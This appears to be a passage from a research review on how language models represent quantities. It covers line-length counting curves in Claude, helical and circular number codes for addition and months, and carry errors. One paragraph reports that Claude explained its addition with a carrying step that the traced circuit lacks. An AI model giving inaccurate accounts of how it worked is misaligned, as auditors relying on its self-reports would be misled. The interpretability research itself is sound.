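A linear probe predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. This result is consistent with the counts lying on either a straight line or a helix, because a linear probe can predict the count from a point's height on the helix.

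### Ten features and one curve

Gurnee and colleagues first found the count in a sparse feature dictionary, where ten features respond to it. Two are active at the word "called" in the example, one responding to counts of about 35 to 55 and the other to about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count grows, as in biological perception of numbers, so the features distinguish counts less finely towards the end of a long line. The researchers compare the features to place cells, neurons in mammals' brains that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

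Each feature's strength rises and falls smoothly, so although one feature by itself looks like a label for a range, the relative strengths of two overlapping features show where the count lies between their peaks. The ten discrete features and the continuous curve are two descriptions of the same state. When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone, they recovered almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

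So an auditor can't conclude from a dictionary's separate entries that the model uses labels. The dictionary is useful because it lets an auditor find relevant states without knowing in advance what to look for, but it also breaks a simple curve into many pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting complications a "complexity tax". For example, a head that rotates the whole curve appears in the dictionary as a long list of interactions between features.

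Dictionaries of different sizes divided the curve into very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues regard this division as in some sense canonical. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to expect a canonical division in general. A dictionary can span a whole curve with a few shared directions, or use many features that each cover one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues found that real dictionaries mix the two, covering some stretches several times, and that different sets of features can describe the same curve equally well. They also warn that changing a single feature may push the activation off the curve instead of along it.

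### Comparing the count with the line width

The model also needs the maximum line length. At each earlier line-break token, it represents the width of the line that just ended as a position on another curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads then compare the two curves.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, the vectors for count and width are only weakly aligned in the residual stream, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 (vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1). A boundary head multiplies the count by its query matrix and the width by its key matrix, which brings the similarity close to 1. The best match for a count is a width a few characters larger, so the head attends most strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

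The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous because it is similar with 5 characters left and with 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes values across the whole range. The number of characters remaining lies on a simpler curve than the character count does, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance.

### Why one dimension is too few and 150 too many

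Suppose the model represented the count $i$ and the width $k$ as lengths along single directions. Ignoring constants, a head's score would then be the product $ik$. A count of 45 characters would score 2,250 on a 50-character line and 4,500 on a 100-character line, even though the longer line is less than half full. The score would always rise with the count, so it would have no peak where the line is about to end.

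Two dimensions solve this problem. If the count is an angle $\omega i$ on a circle and the width is an angle $\omega k$, a head can rotate the count by $\delta$ before comparing them, which gives the score

$$\cos(\omega i + \delta - \omega k)$$

This score peaks when $k - i = \delta/\omega$. If $\delta/\omega$ is 5, the head responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the line width, as long as the counts don't go more than once around the circle.

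Using more dimensions improves the resolution. If the model placed counts on a straight line, with a fixed distance between neighbors such as 41 and 42, the vector for 150 would have to be very long. Vectors of such different lengths cause problems in a transformer, and rescaling them would squeeze the large counts together. A curve with more bends fits more distinguishable positions while keeping the vectors about equally long.

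At the other extreme, the model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This would take 150 dimensions and, as with one-hot vectors, the representations of neighbouring counts would be no more similar than those of distant ones, so noise in the estimate would cause larger errors.

### Whether the next word fits

Near the end of the model, the space remaining on the line and the length of the expected word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, which makes them easy to compare. If we plot one against the other, a straight boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers computed such a boundary from averages in three dimensions and tested it on real text. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranks them correctly 91 percent of the time.

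Some of the errors come from the model's predictions of the next word. The dictionary also contains features that activate only when the predicted word is too long for the line, so at this stage the model turns two amounts into something close to a yes-or-no answer.

### Evidence that the model uses the curve

Gurnee and colleagues removed the six-dimensional subspace from an early layer and found a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Removing six random directions served as the comparison. They also changed the count at the end of the aluminum example by editing the activations of the last two tokens in three early layers:

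$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_{42}$ is the average activation for 42 characters and $\mu_c$ is the average for a different count. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

The boundary heads are better evidence than these swaps that the model uses the order of the counts. The swaps would work equally well if the model had an unrelated label for each count. Each boundary head shifts the whole curve by a few characters with a single linear map. A linear map between two six-dimensional spaces has only 36 adjustable numbers, far too few to match 150 unrelated labels with 150 widths one by one, so the heads can do this only because neighbouring counts have neighbouring positions. This meets the requirement that the model use the structure, so if we set aside the question of hardware, the count is an analog representation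 with a resolution of several characters.

The researchers also used their account to find "visual illusions", pairs of characters that disrupt the count. Some heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to the string @@, which marks positions in lists of changes to code. Inserting @@ in the aluminum example without changing the line's length drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 pairs they tried, most left a line break as the top prediction. The few that didn't, including >> and }}, mostly came from code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention away from the line break also tended to affect the prediction more. The @@ illusion even worked when the researchers asked the model which of two pieces of text was shorter.

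Gurnee and colleagues had made little progress in an earlier attempt to find the mechanism with only probes and patches. They explain that they had trained probes for quantities the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, and hadn't expected the line width to appear only at line breaks. They found the right variables with the help of the dictionary, but dozens of features still seemed to be vaguely about line breaks until they tested them on text with known counts. An auditor whose probe fails may likewise be looking for the wrong variable or reading the wrong token.

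The account doesn't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

### Line breaks in open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so the tests of this account come from open models. In T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), which used lines of 150 characters, models in the GPT-2 family predicted 12 to 20 percent of line breaks correctly, while most of the newer models managed 60 to 78 percent. Size wasn't the main factor, since Pythia-410m got 64 percent and the larger GPT-2-XL only 20 percent. The report suggests that training data matters more.

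The models that predicted line breaks well generally had a clearer curve. In Llama-3.1-8B, three directions held 97 percent of the variance among the averages. The curve made about one full turn over the length of a line, and its angle moved in the same direction in 99 percent of steps, so the angle alone nearly identifies the count. T-Tech's probes locate this information but don't show whether the model uses it.

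In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening on the same Llama model. Without intervention, the model missed the right place for a line break by 13.5 characters on average. Removing the three main directions of the curve sharply increased the error, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues then trained the model to bring its internal states closer to an ideal helix, without ever training it on the correct line breaks. The error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error barely changed, at 12.9 characters. Training on the helix must therefore have improved something outside its three directions as well. The model needs the helix to break lines, but an auditor wouldn't have fixed the line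 breaking by repairing the helix alone.

The curve also seems to develop together with the ability to predict line breaks. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer on this task. Early in training, removing the subspace for the count had no effect. As the curve formed, the model began to predict line breaks accurately, and removing the subspace did more and more damage.

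### Counting down in other tasks

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences with a set number of words and identified three attention heads whose output grows as the sentence nears its end. Like the boundary heads, each is most active over a different range.

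In another experiment, the prompt contained two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by a third. When the researchers replaced the activations at the ends of the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length. Here too, the heads compare a curve for the target length with one for the current position, and these curves show the same ringing as in Claude.

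Dunefsky and colleagues also searched ordinary text for places where the heads' output was strong. They found examples at the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haikus. They picked these examples by hand and ran no interventions on them, so the examples suggest where the model counts down but don't prove that it uses these heads there.

Different ordered quantities may be encoded along different directions. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examines digits, months and size adjectives in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each set lies roughly in order, but in its own subspace, so an auditor couldn't use the direction for digits to read sizes from "tiny" to "gigantic".

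### Positions between the known values

The swaps in Claude used averages for actual counts. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) also tested positions in between, which helps to show whether a model represents an amount or a list of labels. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as how old Bob is if he is five years older than seven-year-old Alice. They fitted a curve through the average activations for each answer, then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points on the way from one answer to another.

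When the points followed the curve, the probability moved smoothly through the neighbouring answers. When they followed a straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any of the answers. When the quantity was age, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with distances along the matching curve of output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between activations.

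This is strong evidence that later steps respond to position on the curve. But Wurgaft and colleagues intervened at layer 28 of a 32-layer model, after which little computation remains. Their results show that the model uses the curve to produce its answer, but they don't show whether it also used the curve to work the answer out.

### Four ordinal tasks

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four other tasks. The tasks involved the number of open brackets, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the sizes of numbers in web text, measured in powers of ten. The table gives the number of directions that account for 90 percent of the variance among the averages, and the best probe scores on new examples.

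| Quantity | Directions | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% |
| Size of number | 4–5 | $R^2$ of 0.54–0.69 |

Bracket depth needs only one direction, as a simple amount would, but that direction mostly separates "no open brackets" from "some open brackets". In the layer of Gemma-2-2B that the paper examines most closely, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical, and only depth 0 stands apart. The probes also scored at least 99 percent on their training examples, largely by learning shortcuts that failed on new ones. Bassi and Tomar think the model can recover the depth from the bracket token itself, but the same bracket can occur at any depth.

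The sizes of numbers did not form a clear curve, and none of the top dictionary features in the Gemma models rose or fell steadily with size. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that most rearranged the indentation levels kept them in order, with a rank correlation of at least 0.77, but the rank correlation for the sizes of numbers was at most 0.23.

Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three main directions between examples with different values. Probe accuracy fell sharply, while swapping random directions usually made almost no difference. They acknowledge that this shows where the information is concentrated, but not whether the model's output depends on it. None of the quantities in this study yet counts as analog by the standard that the line-breaking curve meets.

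### Weber's law

Numbers look more orderly when the experimenter controls the sentences around them. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used methods from psychophysics, which studies how people perceive magnitudes. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference people notice is a constant proportion of the magnitude:

$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} = k$$

The smallest difference a person can notice is about a constant fraction $k$ of the starting magnitude, called the Weber fraction. If $k$ is 0.2, someone who can barely tell 120 grams from 100 needs about 240 grams to notice a difference from 200. One way to produce this pattern is to space magnitudes by their logarithms, so that 5 and 10 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000.

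Cacioli put 19 durations, 14 distances and 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured how far apart their activations were in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in all 96 combinations of two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 upper layers. Its correlation with the measured spacing ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. Cacioli later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, where numbers followed the same pattern.

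Uneven spacing doesn't prevent these states from counting as analog, because logarithms preserve order. The resolution gets coarser as the numbers grow, whereas Maley's definition uses a single resolution for the whole scale. Claude's character-count features widen in a similar way. Cacioli suggests that models learn this spacing because small numbers are much more common in text, but didn't test this by training models on different data. Distances between activations also aren't enough to determine the format, and other smooth compressions might fit equally well.

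The models' behaviour was less consistent. Cacioli asked them which of two quantities was larger, such as "three dozen" or "twenty-eight". Llama's accuracy rose from 75 percent when the quantities differed by 5 percent to 89 percent when one was three times the other. Its estimated Weber fraction was 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and it did no better than chance even when comparing plain numerals. So only one of the two models in the original plan had a Weber fraction in the human range. Qwen's estimate, 0.18, was also in that range, but its interval ran from 0.04 to 1.53.

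Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances, despite spacing them logarithmically. This may be because the questions mixed units, so comparing "1 year" with "200 days" required a conversion. Cacioli had planned a single-unit version for this case but didn't run it.

Cacioli tested whether the models use the spacing by pushing activations along a direction that predicts the logarithm of a number. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic pattern was relatively weak, this changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times the effect of random directions. At layer 23, where the pattern was strongest, the effect was only 1.2 times that of random directions. The contrast between layers was much smaller in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 and 2.3.

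If an analog representation must have a structure that the model uses, Llama's early layers have the better claim to one, even though their spacing is less regular. The layer 23 result is weaker evidence that the model ignores the order there. The probe fitted 4,096 weights to only 26 numbers, so many other directions would have fitted perfectly too. Also, if the numbers lie on a curve, pushing them in a straight line may take them off it, as it did in the experiments on weekdays and ages. Moving the activations along a fitted curve at layer 23 would be a fairer test.

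## How language models add numbers

We can add 36 and 59 by laying rods of 36 and 59 centimetres end to end and measuring the total, or by writing the numerals in columns, adding the digits and carrying a one. Addition is a hard case for the distinction between magnitudes and symbols, because a model could use either kind of state and print "95". Addition also requires more precision than line breaking, since an error of one makes a sum wrong but rarely changes where a line should break.

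### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers used a sparse feature dictionary to trace how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=", following which features strengthen which others. They found two main paths that run in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Later layers combine "near 92" with "ends in 5" to get 95.

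The researchers checked this by reversing groups of features. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the last-digit path became inactive, but the model still computed the rough size and answered 98. When they reversed the features for the rough sizes of the inputs, the last-digit path did not change.

The feature for the pair 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A network needs some intermediate step like this, because no single neuron can detect that two numbers add up to 5. A neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be what it receives when the first number is 1 or 2, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ what it receives when the second is 3 or 4. If it responds to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3, then

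$$u_1 + v_4 > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad u_2 + v_3 > 0$$

Adding these gives $(u_1 + v_3) + (u_2 + v_4) > 0$, so at least one bracket is positive. The neuron must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

The model uses the same table entry in very different texts. In one citation, the journal's volume number was 36 and its numbering implied a start in 1959, so the publication year was 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this kind of reuse from symbols, since one operation applies wherever its inputs appear.

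When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. This is partly right, because the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no carrying step, only the rough estimate that takes its place. A model learns to explain addition from text in which people explain it, but it learns to add by being trained to produce correct answers, so its explanation need not match its method. The tracing method misses part of the computation, so it can't rule out a carry elsewhere in the model. Still, an auditor who relied on Claude's description would have looked for a step that the main circuit doesn't contain.

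### How exact each path has to be

The last-digit path is easier to analyse if we place the digits on a circle, as other studies suggest models do. On a circle with a period of 10, each unit is a turn of 36 degrees. A number ending in 6 sits at 216 degrees and one ending in 9 at 324 degrees. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. A full turn doesn't change the position, so the circle gives the last digit without carrying.

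The answer could then be 85, 95 or 105. The true sum is 95, and a rough estimate selects it if the estimate is off by less than 5, so 92 is good enough. The combined angle can also be slightly wrong. Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so it can be off by up to 18 degrees before another digit is closer. Errors in the two inputs can add up, so if both angles are 10 degrees too large, the sum is 20 degrees off and the last digit comes out as 6 instead of 5.

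The two paths fail in different ways. If the angle is off by a little more than 18 degrees, the answer is usually 94 or 96. If the estimate is off by a little more than 5, the answer is 85 or 105.

A model that used only an estimate would have to get it right to within half a unit, so the circle lets the estimate be ten times less precise. The estimate could itself be an angle on a larger circle:

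| Period | Angle between neighbouring numbers | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6° | 1.8° |
| 10 | 36° | 18° |
| 5 | 72° | 36° |
| 2 | 180° | 90° |

A circle with a period of 100 could identify any number from 0 to 99 by itself, but only if its angle were accurate to within 1.8 degrees. If a circle with a period of 10 supplies the last digit, the larger circle only has to be accurate to within 18 degrees, or 5 units. Circles with periods of 2 and 5 can together determine the last digit (an odd number divisible by 5, for example, must end in 5), and both tolerate larger errors in angle than the circle with a period of 10.

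### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for such circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. All three models treat each number from 0 to 99 as one token. On the 10,000 possible sums of two such numbers, they scored 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the residual-stream vector for a number $a$ as

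$$h_a = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]^\top$$

where $C$ is a matrix that they fit to the data. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which encodes the number as an angle on a circle with period $T$. The first entry grows steadily with $a$ and stretches the circles out into a helix. The best periods were 2, 5, 10 and 100.

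"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" tests whether GPT-J uses the helix by running the model on a sum, replacing the first number's vector with the fitted helix for a different number, and measuring how much the new answer's score rises. At the best layer it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. The helix's circles without its straight line gave 6.83, and a polynomial with as many terms as the helix gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arrangement of numbers.

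GPT-J then appears to add in stages:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two numbers to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

This is the "Clock" algorithm, which researchers first proposed for small transformers that had learned to add numbers on a circle. The second stage is the heart of the method, and Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't work out how the MLPs do it. They suspect an identity such as

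$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

but didn't find the multiplications it requires. The evidence is also weaker for Llama, where the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer. The helix is not a complete account of how GPT-J represents numbers either. It did worse than a plain principal component analysis when the model had to divide by 5, multiply by 1.5 or solve a simple equation.

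Kantamneni and Tegmark also tested what would happen if GPT-J added along a straight line, as we do when we lay rods end to end. The line fitted the numbers from 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, but adding on it gave the right answer less than 20 percent of the time for sums up to 100. GPT-J itself was right more than 80 percent of the time. With an $R^2$ of 0.997, the typical error is still about 1.6 units, and a correct sum needs an error below 0.5. The line would be good enough for a rough estimate, which can be off by 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare GPT-J's use of a different method to people's preference for decimal digits over slide rules.

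GPT-J's mistakes support this division of labour. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent were 10 too low and 27.9 percent were 10 too high, so most had the right last digit but the wrong size. The answers that were 10 too low were no more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which suggests that failing to carry didn't cause them. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly. Scores also tend to be lower for larger numbers, which favours the answer that is 10 too low over the one that is 10 too high.

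### Digits and heuristics

Other researchers describe the same ability in terms of digits. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) analyses a one-layer transformer trained only on addition. The model processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. Large models may do something similar. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) cites work by Tanja Baeumel and others on models that have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even though some of these models encode "347" as a single token.

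Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues gave a third description in 2024, arguing that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics rather than a general algorithm. Particular neurons respond to simple patterns in the inputs or the result, such as a sum in a certain range or with a certain last digit, and each makes the matching answers more likely. None of these neurons computes the sum, but more of them support the correct answer than any other answer.

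The three descriptions conflict less than they seem to. On its own, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is a heuristic. If several such neurons write to the same two directions, their outputs add up to a position on a circle. If later layers use this position only to choose among ten possibilities, it also serves as a digit. The descriptions differ in how close they place the digits to one another. A digit code could place 6 no nearer to 7 than to 1, while a circle with a period of 10 places 6 next to 7.

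### Why the same periods recur

In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They broke the embeddings into waves of different frequencies and ranked the frequencies by strength. The same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all eight models.

Part of the reason is the text that models learn from. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings, which are not language models. The same periods appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others.

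A model's number embeddings can contain a strong wave with a period of 10 without giving the model a usable code for the last digit. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on a transformer's embeddings. It did no better than guessing on those of an LSTM, an older type of network, although the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

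For example, suppose we represent each number by a single value, three times its last digit plus ten times its tens digit. Then 42 becomes 46, 49 becomes 67, and 50 stays at 50. The values rise and fall every ten numbers, which produces a clear wave. But numbers ending in 2 get the values 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96, with numbers ending in other digits scattered between them. A linear probe can only cut the line of values into ten stretches, one for each digit, so it can't sort the numbers by last digit. Fu and colleagues prove that, in general, no linear probe can beat guessing without a wave at the period, but that however strong the wave is, the probe may still fail if numbers with the same remainder are too spread out.

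The researchers then changed the training text to learn what makes the digits readable. When they replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the waves remained but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. Swapping numbers between texts, allowing fewer numbers in each passage and shortening the passages all made the probes less accurate. So a model gets the waves from how often numbers occur, but it learns to separate the digits by seeing numbers together with words and other numbers.

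Fu and colleagues trained models only on addition and found another way that the same circular code can arise. When a long number is split into tokens of three digits each, the model has to compute each token of the answer as a sum modulo 1,000, keeping only the last three digits. This favours circles, because a full turn returns to the same point. When the whole answer fitted in one token, the model could solve the task in other ways, and whether circles appeared varied with the training method.

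Auditors can benefit from the similarity between models if they choose their probes well. Štefánik and colleagues built a probe from sine waves and used it to read numbers in ordinary sentences. It was over 90 percent accurate in most cases, and a probe trained on one layer usually worked on most others. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on those prompts did much worse on ordinary text.

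### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 into February. Many language models represent months on a circle with twelve positions, and a model could get the same answer by turning this circle halfway round, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't use this method.

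The model was given questions about months, weekdays and hours of the day, as well as ordinary sums. For steps of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82 percent of the questions about months, 92 percent about weekdays and 97 percent about hours. Most mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as in "two months after December".

Feucht and colleagues first used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the two inputs. At the last token, they could swap the starting month and the number of months separately until just before the MLP of layer 18. Right after this MLP, swaps of the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, while swaps of the answer began to work. The same layer also combined the inputs for weekdays, hours and plain addition. Probes found the circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model, but at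 the last token they found it only from about layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the inputs.

The strongest evidence comes from patching between the tasks. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=", took the part of the activation that holds the sum, 14, and put it into a question about months. If the model works with numbers at this point, it should answer "February" whatever the question. It did so about as often as it correctly answers ordinary questions about months. For all three cycles, the patch gave the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time.

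They then patched in the other direction, putting the state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum. The model output 14, or sometimes 114. Counting both, the prediction held in over 60 percent of cases, and the model never output a month. The patched states also distinguished 9 from 21, which both lead to September and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

The answer 114 makes sense if the model encodes the sum on circles. Feucht and colleagues found circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and 14 and 114 have the same position on all six. They suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds here because sums of months never reach 100.

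Patching also showed where some wrong answers came from. To find the month twenty months after October, the model should add 20 and 10, get 30 and convert that to "June". When the model got questions like this wrong, patching its state into an ordinary sum revealed the correct total in 63 percent of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. An auditor who saw only the wrong month couldn't tell this from a mistake in the addition.

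### Twenty-eight neurons

In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 percent of those in the layer's MLP, do most of the adding. When Feucht and colleagues switched them off, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95 to 24 percent, but it fell only to 86 percent when they instead switched off all the other neurons in the MLP. The neurons that matter for calculations with months and weekdays are all among the 28.

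The neurons form groups, one for each period. Those in the group for 5, for example, activate on every fifth sum and write to the two directions that form the circle with a period of 5. We can picture each neuron's output as an arrow on this circle, whose length depends on how active the neuron is. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows in each group add up to one that points to the position of 22. The neurons are therefore both a collection of heuristics and a mechanism for computing angles.

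Llama's MLPs may also supply the multiplication missing from the account of GPT-J. For each neuron, they compute two values and multiply them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one value depends on the starting point and the other on the number of steps, at least for the cyclic tasks. The formula for $\cos(x+y)$ needs a product of this kind.

Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours. This fits the tolerances in the table above, since neighbouring numbers are close together on the large circles but opposite each other on the period-2 circle.

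The researchers also used the circles to steer the model. They trained probes for the angles on ordinary sums, then used the probes to change the angles in questions about months. Changing the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should turn "July" into "June", and such changes generally had the predicted effect. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size to get this effect, so other parts of the state may also encode the sum.

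Their account covers only one model and questions that count forwards, and it doesn't explain how the later layers turn 14 into February. It is still a warning to auditors, because a probe would have found a clean circle of months in this model, and the obvious guess about how the model uses that circle would have been wrong.

### Slips at the carry

Models that read each digit as a separate token have to write a long sum from left to right, so they must know what to carry from columns they haven't written yet. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

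They propose that the model doesn't work out the carry as a whole number. It first estimates a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

$$\Phi = \sum_{j\ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

Here $r_j$ is the sum of the digits in the column $j$ places to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, and adding the carry gives 6, the first digit of the answer, 651.

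If the estimate is noisy, the model should make mistakes mainly when the potential is close to a whole number. Let $\delta$ be the part of $\Phi$ after the decimal point and $\sigma$ the typical size of the noise. The chance of an error is then

$$P(\text{error}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right) + Q\!\left(\frac{1-\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The first term covers carries that come out too low, and the second covers those that come out too high. The model's off-by-one errors followed this curve fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.80 and $\sigma$ of about 0.05. At a potential of 1.51, such an error should practically never occur. At 1.98, the formula gives a chance of about 34 percent.

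A procedure that works only with digits could produce a similar pattern. Suppose the digits in the next column add to 19. The potential then lies between 1.9 and 2.2, and the correct carry depends on the columns further right. A model that used only the next column to predict the carry would have to guess, so it too would make most of its mistakes near whole numbers. Wen and colleagues cite research that found this one-column lookahead in language models. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by holding the next column fixed and varying the digits to its right.

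Other results favour a continuous carry. In a two-dimensional map of the final layer, states with the same column sum lie along a path in order of their potential, even when their correct carry is the same. When Wen and colleagues pushed activations along this path, states close to the boundary between two digits switched to the other digit after a small push, while states far from it needed a larger one. This intervention is less informative than the error curve, because pushing from the average state for "4" towards the one for "5" in the final layer should change the output however the model computed the carry.

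The column sum behaves more like a digit. A probe read its last digit with 98.6 percent accuracy, even though the test included many wrong answers. When Wen and colleagues recomputed the model's output from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, 86.7 percent of the digits were correct. Using the true carry instead of the probe's reading raised accuracy to 96.0 percent, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5 percent. So Qwen may use both formats at once, with a digit for the column sum and an amount for the carry.

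### Near misses in multiplication

Bolton and colleagues tested whether the same account explains errors in multiplication. They gave five small models 16,991 problems, ranging from single-digit numbers to three-digit numbers times four-digit numbers. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4 percent right. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1 percent on average, so they were usually about the right size despite having incorrect digits.

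The noisy carry didn't explain the errors in products of two two-digit numbers, where its curve fitted worse than a flat line. Multiplication involves much larger carries than addition, with a carry potential of 17 for 99 × 99 but always below 3 for a sum of three numbers. The carries from several partial products also mix, which may hide a pattern present in each.

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B. When the model wrote a wrong digit in the tens column, the digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) in 92.7 percent of 3,542 cases, compared with the 44.4 percent expected from random wrong digits. The model was therefore more likely to write 4 or 8 in place of 6 than 5 or 7. In the two highest columns, 64 and 85 percent of the errors were off by one, as in addition, although few problems had answers that long.

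The result for the tens column doesn't hold for language models in general. The rate was 69.5 percent in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and at chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. The last two models solved less than 30 percent of the problems, so they may have been guessing too often for a pattern to show.

Štefánik and colleagues tested the link between circular codes and mistakes more directly. They took multiplications and divisions that models had got wrong and moved the activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. Depending on the model and layer, this corrected up to 30 percent of the multiplications and 42 percent of the divisions. This shows that the pattern affects what the model writes, but the method can't be used to repair a model in use because it requires knowing the right answer.

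### A third kind of code

A position on a circle resembles a magnitude because a small disturbance only moves it to a nearby position, but it also resembles a digit because later layers can use it to choose one of ten possibilities. Neither description fits completely. The angle starts again after every full turn, which Maley's magnitudes don't do, and it can move continuously, whereas the wheels of Lewis's odometer move in steps. Models do round at the end, when they choose a token, and Claude's pair features treat last digits as separate categories. But the outputs of the 28 neurons in Llama add up to an angle, which later layers still have to turn into a number or a month.

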